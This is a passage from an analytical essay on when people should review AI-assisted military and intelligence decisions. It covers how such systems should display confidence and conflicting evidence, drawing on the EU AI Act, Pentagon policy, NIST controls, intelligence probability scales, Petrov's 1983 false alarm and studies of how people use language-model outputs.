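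The sample has to be random. If a supervisor picks reports that look odd, the sample will leave out false reports that look ordinary, and the triggers probably missed those too. Mixing the sampled reports with the flagged ones also helps, so that reviewers don't know which are which. Planted cases, like the false images at airport checkpoints, test whether reviewers are paying attention, while a random sample tests whether the triggers send them the right cases.

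A unit can still sample more heavily where errors do the most harm. It might review one in five reports that name a target and one in 100 of the rest, as long as it allows for the different rates when it adds up the results.

### Official rules that name a condition

Most official rules on AI require human involvement, but far fewer specify when a person must step in. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, sets one of the clearest conditions. It applies to remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by features such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This condition is easy to check, and if the reviewers don't respond, nobody may act until they do.

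The article doesn't specify what evidence the two people should see. If they look at the same highlighted face with the same match score, they may make the same mistake. Suppose each would confirm 30 per cent of false matches. Two independent checks would then let 9 per cent through, but if the second person always agrees with the first, the figure stays at 30 per cent.

The two-person check also has large exceptions. Police, migration, border control and asylum authorities are some of the most likely users, but EU or national law can exempt them where lawmakers consider the check disproportionate. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The check also hasn't taken effect yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the rules for this class of system to 2 December 2027.

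Directive 3000.09 also contains something close to a trigger. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The condition is measurable once the commander has set the limits, and the default is to stop.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case that such limits might not cover. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that it spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The drones might still be within their permitted time and area, but it is unclear whether they are allowed to hunt for the tanks one by one. A further condition could settle this in advance, for example by requiring the operator's input whenever a target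 group has split up.

### Official rules that only require a person

The rest of Article 14 is much less specific. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The oversight should be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. These are sensible requirements for a reviewer's tools, but a company could meet them without deciding which cases the reviewer should look at.

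The main standard in Directive 3000.09 has the same gap, because it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't define "appropriate". The directive also doesn't require a person to approve each shot. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy.

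The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover a chatbot that helps write an intelligence report, even if the report leads to an armed boarding. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software used to get from data to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would move toward this by extending the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence planning, target development and recommendations to attack.

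The January 2023 text may already have been replaced. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September, and annual reviews after that. It set the same deadline for a policy on AI in national security systems generally and for a classified annex.

The memorandum itself names no condition for human review. Agencies must adopt AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". Commanders and heads of agencies remain accountable for respecting civil liberties and the law. EPIC, a privacy group that opposes the memorandum, criticizes it in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* for giving agencies little information about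 how to do this. The policy or the classified annex might provide some of the missing detail.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. This has some merit, because a commander who expects to answer for a mistake has a reason to check. But it doesn't help the commander decide which of a thousand reports to check, and a commander under pressure may worry more about being blamed for acting too late.

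International statements are looser still. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China's account of the talks called for AI to remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. Even if one had, the steps towards boarding the Chinese ship would have met the requirement, because people were involved in all of them.

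On 21 November, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The drafters could still include specific conditions for human review, but the decision is about weapons, so software that only advises people may again fall outside the rules.

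### A rule with blanks to fill in

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls that many government agencies and companies use. Its Human Reviews control, reproduced in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), requires an organisation to enforce human review of certain information flows under certain conditions. NIST can't know what every organisation needs, so it leaves the flows and conditions blank for each one to fill in. An organisation that adopts the control therefore has to write down a condition, which an auditor can ask to see.

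Thiergart and colleagues specify review triggers for AI companies that want to protect their most valuable models from hostile states. In their draft, a person reviews incoming data when an automated detector flags it as potentially malicious, when the detector has a processing error, or when a case is ambiguous. A program can recognise the first two conditions, but "ambiguous" is as vague as "uncertain" unless the rule defines it numerically, for example as a detector score between 40 and 60 per cent.

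The draft lets an organisation review either all the quarantined data or a sample of it, depending on how many people it has and how many false alarms it gets. One stated purpose of the review is to discover kinds of attack that the detectors don't yet recognise. Reviewing quarantined data is a poor way to do that, since an attack the detectors don't recognise will usually have passed through. A random sample of the data that passed would be more likely to include one.

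The NIST catalogue also has a control that requires two people to approve certain actions, which each organisation lists for itself. It advises organisations to consider the risks of requiring two approvals where public safety depends on an immediate response, the same problem that arises in air defence.

### A mandatory pause after civilian harm

All these rules concern a single case or a single weapon. Brian Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, proposes a trigger for a whole system. If credible evidence showed that an AI-assisted attack had caused grave civilian harm, the military would have to suspend the system in comparable missions, allow an independent review of the data and the approval process, and publicly explain the system's role. Hudson wants Congress to write this rule into law. Hudson based the rule on the "error budget" in software engineering, under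 which a team stops releasing new features once a service has failed more often than an agreed limit.

The law of war already requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes clear that the target isn't military. That rule specifies a condition and the action it blocks, but it applies to one attack at a time. If old data in a shared database caused the mistake, the next target may come from the same database. Hudson's pause would give investigators time to find such a cause. The Red Cross has made a milder recommendation, that armed forces retest or suspend AI systems when concerns arise about their reliability, safety or legality.

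The proposal leaves open what counts as credible, grave and comparable, and when the suspension ends. These choices matter because the US military's Maven targeting platform supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to Hudson. A broad suspension would remove Maven from most of a war, and commanders might then choose targets using older and worse information, which could kill more civilians. An enemy could also fabricate evidence of a massacre to trigger a suspension.

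A narrower version would avoid much of this. The pause could cover only targets that depend on the same database or type of data as the failed strike, and start within a day of a preliminary finding by an official outside the chain of command. It could end once reviewers had rechecked those targets. This would still be disruptive in the middle of a war, but the disruption would be closer in scale to the problem.

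### The case for flexible wording

Officials often leave the wording loose on purpose. Just Security cites a 2016 statement at the United Nations in which the US said that the right level of human judgment depends on where a weapon operates, what it does, how it might fail and how much time there is. A two-hour limit on the age of a sighting suits a merchant ship, but would be needlessly strict for a bridge and useless for a missile.

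Published numbers also help opponents. Anyone who knows that a navy accepts photographs up to 14 days old can stage a scene for the camera and wait. And a detailed rule can go out of date quickly when the technology changes every few months, a risk reflected in the new yearly review of Directive 3000.09.

The argument against loose wording is that organisations can name a human reviewer instead of checking anything. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They draw on Ben Green, who argues that human oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. An organisation may also avoid some protections in the EU's data protection law by having someone click "approve", because those protections apply only to decisions based solely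 on automated processing.

Both sides raise valid concerns, and the NIST control suggests how to meet most of them. A law or directive can stay general as long as it requires each unit to write its own conditions before using a system and gives an inspector the right to read and test them. The numbers in those conditions can remain secret. Some soldiers are already drafting procedures without waiting for official doctrine. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, offers five draft procedures on AI targeting for units to adapt.

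## How should the system show its confidence?

When a system hands a case to a reviewer, the way it expresses its confidence affects what the reviewer does. Intelligence agencies have worked on this problem since the 1950s, because their analysts also write uncertain judgments that other people will act on.

### What probability words mean to readers

In March 1951, US intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, while the planners had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board, who had all agreed to the wording, and their figures ranged from 20 to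 80 per cent.

Kent and a colleague drew up a chart to fix the meanings of phrases about probability. Their first version had 11, more than the evidence in a typical report could support, so they cut it to five. "Almost certain" meant about 93 per cent, give or take 6, and "probable" meant 75, give or take 12. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought the chart gave language a bogus precision, and Kent stopped trying to get everyone to adopt it.

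*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive better known as ICD 203, now sets a mandatory scale for all US intelligence agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues the directive.

| Term | Alternative term | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
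| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale helps only readers who know it, and other organisations have their own. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several of them. "Very likely" means 90 to 100 per cent to the UN's climate panel and 90 to 95 per cent to the European Food Safety Authority.

Language models add another mismatch. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 models on 11 probability expressions and found that the models assign higher probabilities to these expressions than people do. If a model writes "likely" about something it rates at 80 per cent, a reader may take it to mean 70. A model that reads an analyst's "unlikely" can also treat the threat as more probable than the analyst intended.

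### Why one number is not enough

ICD 203 distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the quality of the evidence behind that estimate. It uses "confidence" for the quality of the evidence, whereas AI developers use it for the probability itself. The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since a phrase like "high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread.

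A commander who sees only "60 per cent" can't tell whether it is worth waiting for more evidence. Suppose two reports each give a 60 per cent chance that a ship is carrying weapons parts. The first rests on months of surveillance, and another photograph would not change the estimate. The second rests on one blurred photograph, and a better one would move the estimate to either 95 or 5 per cent. With the losses used earlier, 200 for a false alarm and 50 for a miss, both reports give an expected loss of 80 for boarding the ship now and 30 for letting it go. Waiting for a new photograph would cut the expected loss to about 7 in the second case, but in the first case it would not help.

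Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* divides the quality of a judgment into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable analysts disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate. Before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in 2011, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was there at 95 per cent, and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60. When President Obama asked about the gap, Morell explained that the agency's mistakes over Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Averaging the two figures would have hidden his doubts about the evidence.

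A judgment can also be very likely when the evidence for it is poor. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a reactor in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme, but that he had only low confidence in that judgment because nobody had found the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to strike the reactor.

The US National Intelligence University criticises this whole approach in a 2019 research paper. Its example of a "nonsensical" judgment is a low-confidence judgment that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow. Hayden's briefing was very close to that, but it made sense because he explained which evidence was missing. The paper is more persuasive on how the labels work in practice. Agencies define them differently, readers find them confusing, and most reports seem to end up as "moderate". A plain sentence about what evidence is missing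 would probably be more useful than any of the three labels.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether officials can use this information. They gave 223 national security professionals three invented decisions, such as whether to raid a compound where rebels might be holding hostages. They set the chance that the hostages were there at either 60 or 75 per cent and varied each of the three parts separately. The probability, the level of disagreement and the scope for new information all affected support for the proposals, while the effect of reliable evidence fell just short of statistical significance. The scope for new information had twice as much effect on officials' willingness to wait as on their other answers. The officials noticed the differences, but the scenarios had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show that their decisions improved.

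### Words, numbers, shades and sets

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed statements from US intelligence reports to 924 members of the public and asked them what range of probabilities the writers meant. The researchers measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range. If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1 to 15 per cent and the official range is 5 to 20, the ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover, an overlap of 53 per cent.

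The average overlap was 32 per cent with words alone and 66 per cent when the official range followed the word in brackets. A pop-up note or a link to the scale helped little, perhaps because few readers use them. In an earlier study of climate reports, people opened the linked table only about one time in eight.

The system may not need words to show its confidence. In an experiment with 1,202 people, reported in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) found that numbers, with or without words, worked better than words alone. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* suggests giving only a numerical range, which can then show the analyst's own uncertainty. For example, an analyst could write "60 to 65 per cent" instead of "likely", which has a fixed range of 55 to 80 per cent.

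An organisation that wants to keep words such as "unlikely" should put the number first. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments in which "unlikely (20% chance)" led people to expect more extreme outcomes than "20% chance (unlikely)". Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that numbers do the reverse. A reviewer who is supposed to decide independently is therefore better off with a number.

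Many dashboards use colour bands, but there is less evidence for them. The closest test, *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025), used shades of grey. In it, 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets judged from a network chart how likely each of 12 people was to belong to an insurgent group. The lines on the chart showed probability through words, darkness or thickness. Participants understood the intended probability better from words than from thickness, but there was no clear difference between words and darkness. Their estimates varied widely with all three. They had no key to the shades, and a key might have helped. Even with a key, a colour band hides differences within it. If amber covers 60 to 90 per cent, answers at 61 and 89 per cent look the same, although the first is about three and a half times as likely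 to be wrong.

A system can also show a set of possible answers, such as "machine parts or weapons components", because a reviewer who sees only "weapons components" may overestimate how likely that answer is. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 national security officials, mostly from NATO countries and their partners. Some estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others estimated the chance of the reverse. The average estimates for such pairs should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a claim is true than why it is false. Friedman recommends considering several hypotheses together, but the survey didn't compare displays, so it supports showing sets only indirectly. The system should also show a probability for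 each answer, or the reviewer may assume that they are equally likely.

### Does the display change decisions?

Understanding a confidence score correctly is useful only if it helps the reviewer decide. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises earlier work with mixed results. In one experiment, people accepted more of an AI's high-confidence recommendations than its low-confidence ones, but their decisions were no better overall because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In another, phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate.

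Their own experiment used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI tries to pick it out from 24. The 210 participants decided whether to accept each choice. The AI, an older model, was right only 36 per cent of the time.

| What participants saw | Correct choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
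| The same, with doubt expressed on about half of the wrong choices | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with doubt expressed when the AI's own estimate was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

The precise description helped people reject wrong choices without making them reject more correct ones, since they could compare it with what the person had asked for. The well-placed doubts helped even more, but the researchers placed them using knowledge of which choices were wrong, which no working system would have. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the doubts went, people's acceptance rate was 7 points lower for wrong choices than with the description alone, but also 18 points lower for correct ones. On these puzzles, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right choices from wrong ones.

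### Why a good explanation can mislead

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' internal probabilities with how much people trusted the models' answers after reading their explanations. The study involved 301 people and three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o). Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right without seeing the model's own probability.

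People generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at picking out the errors. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal probability was higher for the right one 75 to 78 per cent of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, and a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling whether it was correct.

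The experiment's design suggests a reason. The researchers asked the model to explain its answer after it had chosen one, so it wrote an explanation whether the answer was right or wrong. A person who writes a clear and detailed argument usually knows something about the subject, but a language model can write just as fluently about a cargo it has misidentified. A longer explanation also gives the reader more reasons to believe the claim, but seldom more reasons to doubt it.

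Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 49.8 per cent of questions correctly after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation, though their confidence had risen. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations changed neither people's confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI. The content of an explanation probably matters more than its presence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12 per cent. Stated confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched.

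In intelligence work, the evidence behind an answer often goes missing. Jacquelyn Schneider told Keating that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. A well-written summary adds to this problem because it reads as if someone has already checked the sources.

### What to show beside the number

A reviewer needs four things to make sense of a confidence figure:

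- The question it refers to. As in the earlier example of false manifests, the chance that a manifest lists machine tools is not the chance that the ship is carrying them.
- The system's record on similar cases, as a count. "Right in 31 of 40" is more informative than "78 per cent", because it shows that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62 to 88 per cent.
- The age and origin of the data, including when someone last observed each fact and which documents repeat the same source.
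- The finding that would change the answer, so that the reviewer knows what to look for first.

Much of this is already standard for human analysts under ICD 203. They should describe the quality and age of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, identify signs that would change their judgment.

The invented ship from the previous section shows the difference. A system might summarise that case as follows:

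> Multiple independent sources confirm with 96 per cent confidence that the vessel is transporting missile parts. Satellite imagery, signals intelligence and allied reporting are all consistent with this assessment.

The paragraph is fluent and mostly accurate, but it omits the port call and counts one intercept twice. Suppose inspectors have checked 40 earlier cargoes that the system identified with at least 95 per cent confidence, and found that it was right about what was loaded in 31 of them. Suppose also that an analyst who knows the port thinks there is an even chance the crates are still aboard. The estimated chance that the system identified the cargo correctly and that it is still aboard is then 31/40 × 0.5, or about 39 per cent.

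| Part | Revised summary |
|---|---|
| Question | Is the ship carrying missile parts today? |
| Likelihood | About 39% (unlikely). The system's original figure was 96%. |
| Quality of evidence | Weak. Nobody has seen the cargo since the ship called at a port, and the estimate depends heavily on one analyst's knowledge of that port. |
| Record | The system correctly identified the loaded cargo in 31 of 40 similar cases. |
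| Age and origin | A photograph of crates, 11 days old; one intercepted message, which the allied report also quotes. The port call was six days ago. |
| What would change the answer | Proof that the crates are still aboard would raise the figure to about 78%. Proof that the crew unloaded them would reduce it to almost zero. |

This takes longer to read than the original, but it gives the reviewer the task of finding out what happened in port. A system could fill in most of the table if the organisation keeps records of past cases. Someone who knows the port has to estimate the chance that the crates are still aboard, and the table should make clear that this figure is a person's estimate.

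### When a displayed number helps

A displayed confidence score is useful only if it is reasonably well calibrated and tends to be lower when the system is wrong. The second condition is hard to meet. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a model must discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25 to 5 per cent.

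People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated system if they find out quickly when it is wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people use only an AI's confidence scores to judge whether its answers were right, with feedback after each of 50 rounds. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55 per cent in the first ten rounds to 87 per cent in the last ten. When the researchers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44 per cent of participants failed to learn the pattern. The task was easier than most real ones, because the scores separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly. Intelligence reviewers seldom get such quick feedback, so the organisation should correct the confidence scores before displaying them.

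The reviewer also has to know something the system does not. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording of the explanation matched the model's real confidence, people were better at recognising doubtful answers, but their own answers were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people rejected the model's answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Most had no specialist knowledge, so they could recognise a doubtful answer but not find a better one. In the ship case, the analyst could improve on the system's answer by looking up the port call.

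Reviewers may also be overconfident. When the officials in Friedman's survey gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true only about 57 per cent of the time. When they said "almost certain", they were wrong 32 per cent of the time. These were quick survey answers, and officials would presumably take more care over a real case. Friedman had some of them spend two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been, and their average Brier score improved from 0.291 to 0.274. That is a worthwhile improvement for two minutes of reading, but they would still have scored better, at 0.25, by answering "50 per cent" to every question.

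## How should the system show conflicts it has not resolved?

A single confidence figure can hide a conflict in the evidence. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, treat disagreement between people and machines as a reason to investigate instead of an error to remove, but a reviewer can investigate a disagreement only if the system shows it.

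### Five kinds of conflict

| Conflict | Example | What to find out first |
|---|---|---|
| Source against source | A manifest lists pumps, but an intercepted message mentions missile parts. | Which source was in a position to know |
| Model against model | One AI system labels a vehicle in a photograph a missile launcher, and another labels it a crane. | What a trained analyst sees in the same photograph |
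| Person against machine | A system flags a ship that a customs officer considers harmless. | What the officer knows that the system doesn't, and the reverse |
| New data against old | A register lists a building as a factory, but a recent photograph shows market stalls. | Whether the building changed use or the register was always wrong |
| Missing confirmation | A satellite system reports missiles, but radar shows nothing. | Whether the radar should have seen them by now |

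A program can detect most of these conflicts by comparing two claims. A missing confirmation involves only one claim, so someone has to write down beforehand what else should be observable if the claim is true.

How the system should show a conflict depends on the type of conflict. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, sorted 458 web searches by the kind of disagreement in the results. They recommend using the newer source when the older one is out of date, presenting both sides when experts disagree, and leaving out a source that is simply wrong. The last rule is risky in security work, because deciding which source is false may be the reviewer's main task, and the reviewer would want to know about a planted document.

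### The missing confirmation of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet satellite system that watched for American missiles. The system reported one launch and then four more, according to Physics Today. The Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, according to the US National Park Service. An American attack may therefore have seemed plausible.

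Petrov told his commanders it was a false alarm. He expected a real attack to involve a barrage of missiles, and the system showed only five. Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles minutes after the satellites did, showed nothing. An account on RallyPoint, a social network for the US military, adds that he didn't yet trust the new satellite system and thought the alert had passed its 30 layers of verification too quickly. Sunlight on high clouds had caused the alarm. In a 2013 interview, Petrov said he had never been sure that the alarm was false.

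The blank radar screen was strong evidence against an attack only if the radar was working and any missiles would already have come into range. Suppose the chance of a real attack was 50 per cent before anyone looked at the radar. If the radar detects 95 per cent of real attacks once the missiles are in range, and never shows missiles that aren't there, a blank screen at that point cuts the chance to about 5 per cent. A minute after launch, though, the missiles would still be out of range and the screen would be blank either way, so the chance would still be 50 per cent.

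A display should show what confirmation is expected, when it is due and whether the sensor is working. "Ground radar: working, missiles due in range by 00:30, none seen" is more useful to a duty officer than "Ground radar: no data".

RFE/RL reports that in 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have considered using nuclear weapons on the basis of a single system, because the decision required confirmation from several. The mission had an interest in playing down the danger, but the rule it described is a sensible trigger for human review.

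### What an average hides

Suppose two sources estimate the chance that a ship is carrying weapons parts. The average is 50 per cent whether one source gives 95 and the other 5, or both give 50. Sources that give 95 and 5 probably know different things. Perhaps one saw the crates go aboard and the other saw them come off. If both give 50, there is no disagreement to explain, and only new evidence will help.

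As with the blurred photograph in the previous section, the uncertainty is worth investigating. With the same losses, letting the ship go has an expected loss of 25. Finding out which of the two conflicting estimates to believe would cut that to about 6.

The average of several people's estimates is often more accurate than a typical individual estimate. A system can calculate an average as long as it prints the separate estimates beside it. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) similarly recommends that software checking claims against PubMed, Google and Wikipedia give a separate confidence for each source.

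When sources disagree about a quantity, the average may be a figure that none of them supports. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of conflicting historical accounts, gives the example of one source reporting 15,000 casualties and another reporting 1,500; the average is 8,250.

### Three reports from one origin

Agreement between sources can mislead as well. Suppose a claim has a 20 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4, and each independent report of it is four times as likely if it is true as if it is false:

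three reports with separate origins: 1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, or 94%

three reports copied from one origin: 1/4 × 4 = 1, or 50%

Repeating a claim adds no evidence, but it can change a language model's answer. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 freely downloadable models pairs of tables with different facts about the same invented person, building or company. With one table from each source, the models tended to favour a government agency over a social media user. When the user's table appeared twice under the same username, all 13 favoured the user. When a single table credited two users, the models still favoured the agency, so the repeated text seems to have mattered more than the number of sources. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually did not fully restore their original preference.

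It would be safer to group copied reports before the model reads them and to label them "three reports, one origin" on the display. This is harder than deleting duplicates, because a translation or summary that omits its source doesn't look like a copy. If nobody can trace a report's origin, the display should mark it as a possible copy.

### Do language models mention the disagreement?

Language models often don't mention conflicts in the text they are given. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026) describes a test in which 12 models had to name, for example, the chief executive of an invented company, using a collection of news articles. Two sentences added to the collection each gave a different name. Even when the collection was only about 1,000 words long, no model gave both names in more than 23 of 2,400 queries, and GPT-5.2 never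 did. The instruction to give "only the full name" invites a single answer, but the models still missed most of the conflicts in tests without it.

Most of the models were also less likely to choose a name from a Russian article, and the models generally tended to favour the language of the question. An analyst who asks in English about a mixture of English and Russian sources could therefore get a one-sided answer with no sign that the sources conflict.

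Models do better when told to look for contradictions. Östling and Kurfalı cite research in which the best models found about 60 per cent of planted contradictions when told to search for them. In tests by Cattan and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash handled conflicting opinions properly 36 per cent of the time by default and 73 per cent when it first had to name the type of conflict. When there was no conflict, that step lowered its score from 78 to 75 per cent.

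General instructions to be balanced achieve much less. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) had three models write short reports on 100 topics from documents that contradicted each other. About half of the claims in the reports were supported by some documents and contradicted by others, and detailed instructions to hedge and attribute claims barely changed this. The measure is somewhat harsh, since it can count a sentence that fairly reports both sides as two contested claims.

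Checking the draft after it was written worked better. In this method, a model splits the text into single claims, compares each claim with each document separately, and marks whether the document supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A claim that some documents support and others contradict is a conflict. On 2,293 test items, the method found 90 per cent of the conflicts and wrongly reported one in about 2 per cent of the items that had none. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also retried a quiz about common misconceptions after being given the conflicts behind its answers. It corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right ones to wrong. A review trigger could use the same marks, although checking a report's 20 claims against 15 documents would take 300 comparisons.

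A model may find a conflict without being able to settle it. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The best score was 68 per cent when the sources differed because of their dates, 62 per cent when one contained misinformation, and 44 per cent when the conflict lay in the reasoning. Newer models would probably do better. The paper also found that summaries relied too heavily on whichever document came first. An organisation can test for this by shuffling the documents and running the summary again.

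### What the reviewer should see

The following display is for an invented case in which customs officers must decide whether to raid a warehouse.

| Part | Warehouse case, 4 December |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the warehouse hold missile guidance units today? |
| Evidence for | An intercepted phone call mentions "control units" at this address (2 December). An allied report quotes the same call. |
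| Evidence against | A customs record lists irrigation pumps (20 November). |
| Missing confirmation | Known missile stores in the area have armed guards. A working camera has shown none here since 28 November. |
| Estimates | Signals team 80%, customs team 15% |
| Strongest alternative | The caller meant the electronic controllers for the pumps. |
| Deciding fact | The part number on the crates, which an inspector can read by 15:00 |
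| Dissent | Ruth Penhaligon, signals team: 30%, because the caller has sold pumps for years |

The deciding fact has to be one that would differ depending on which explanation is true. A photograph of sealed crates wouldn't help, because both pumps and guidance units come in crates.

The system names Penhaligon as the dissenter, instead of writing "some analysts disagree", so that the reviewer knows whom to phone. The dissent also has to appear on the decision-maker's screen, because a warning in a separate file can go unread, as an analyst's note on Minab did. But naming dissenters leaves them open to reprisals. RFE/RL reports that Petrov's superiors later reprimanded him over paperwork and reassigned him, and that, by his account, the false alarm had embarrassed senior officers. An organisation that wants honest dissent may have to protect the people who give it.

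Parts of this display come from the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method in official US and British handbooks for analysts. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (Heuer, 1999) sets it out in eight steps. The analyst lists the plausible explanations and the evidence, then marks in a grid whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most in its favour. Heuer, a CIA veteran, called the method "surprisingly effective" and valued the record it leaves of an analyst's reasoning.

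Experiments provide little evidence that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) improves judgment. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) asked 227 people to judge the probabilities of two explanations from evidence of varying reliability. People who used ACH gave probabilities that were no more coherent than those from people who used no method. In an earlier experiment with intelligence analysts, the ACH group's judgments were less coherent than the control group's and marginally less accurate.

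One possible reason is that the grid leaves out the base rate. Dhami (2019) notes that the method can depart from Bayes' theorem, the mathematical rule for updating probabilities, when one explanation is much more likely than the others from the start. In the earlier example of one guilty ship in 10,000, even a flag from a good system was probably false, but the grid would still count it against the innocent explanation.

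The warehouse display therefore keeps the alternative explanation and the deciding fact but doesn't count marks. This may not improve anyone's estimates either, but it gives the reviewer a part number to look up.

### When another reader settles the difference

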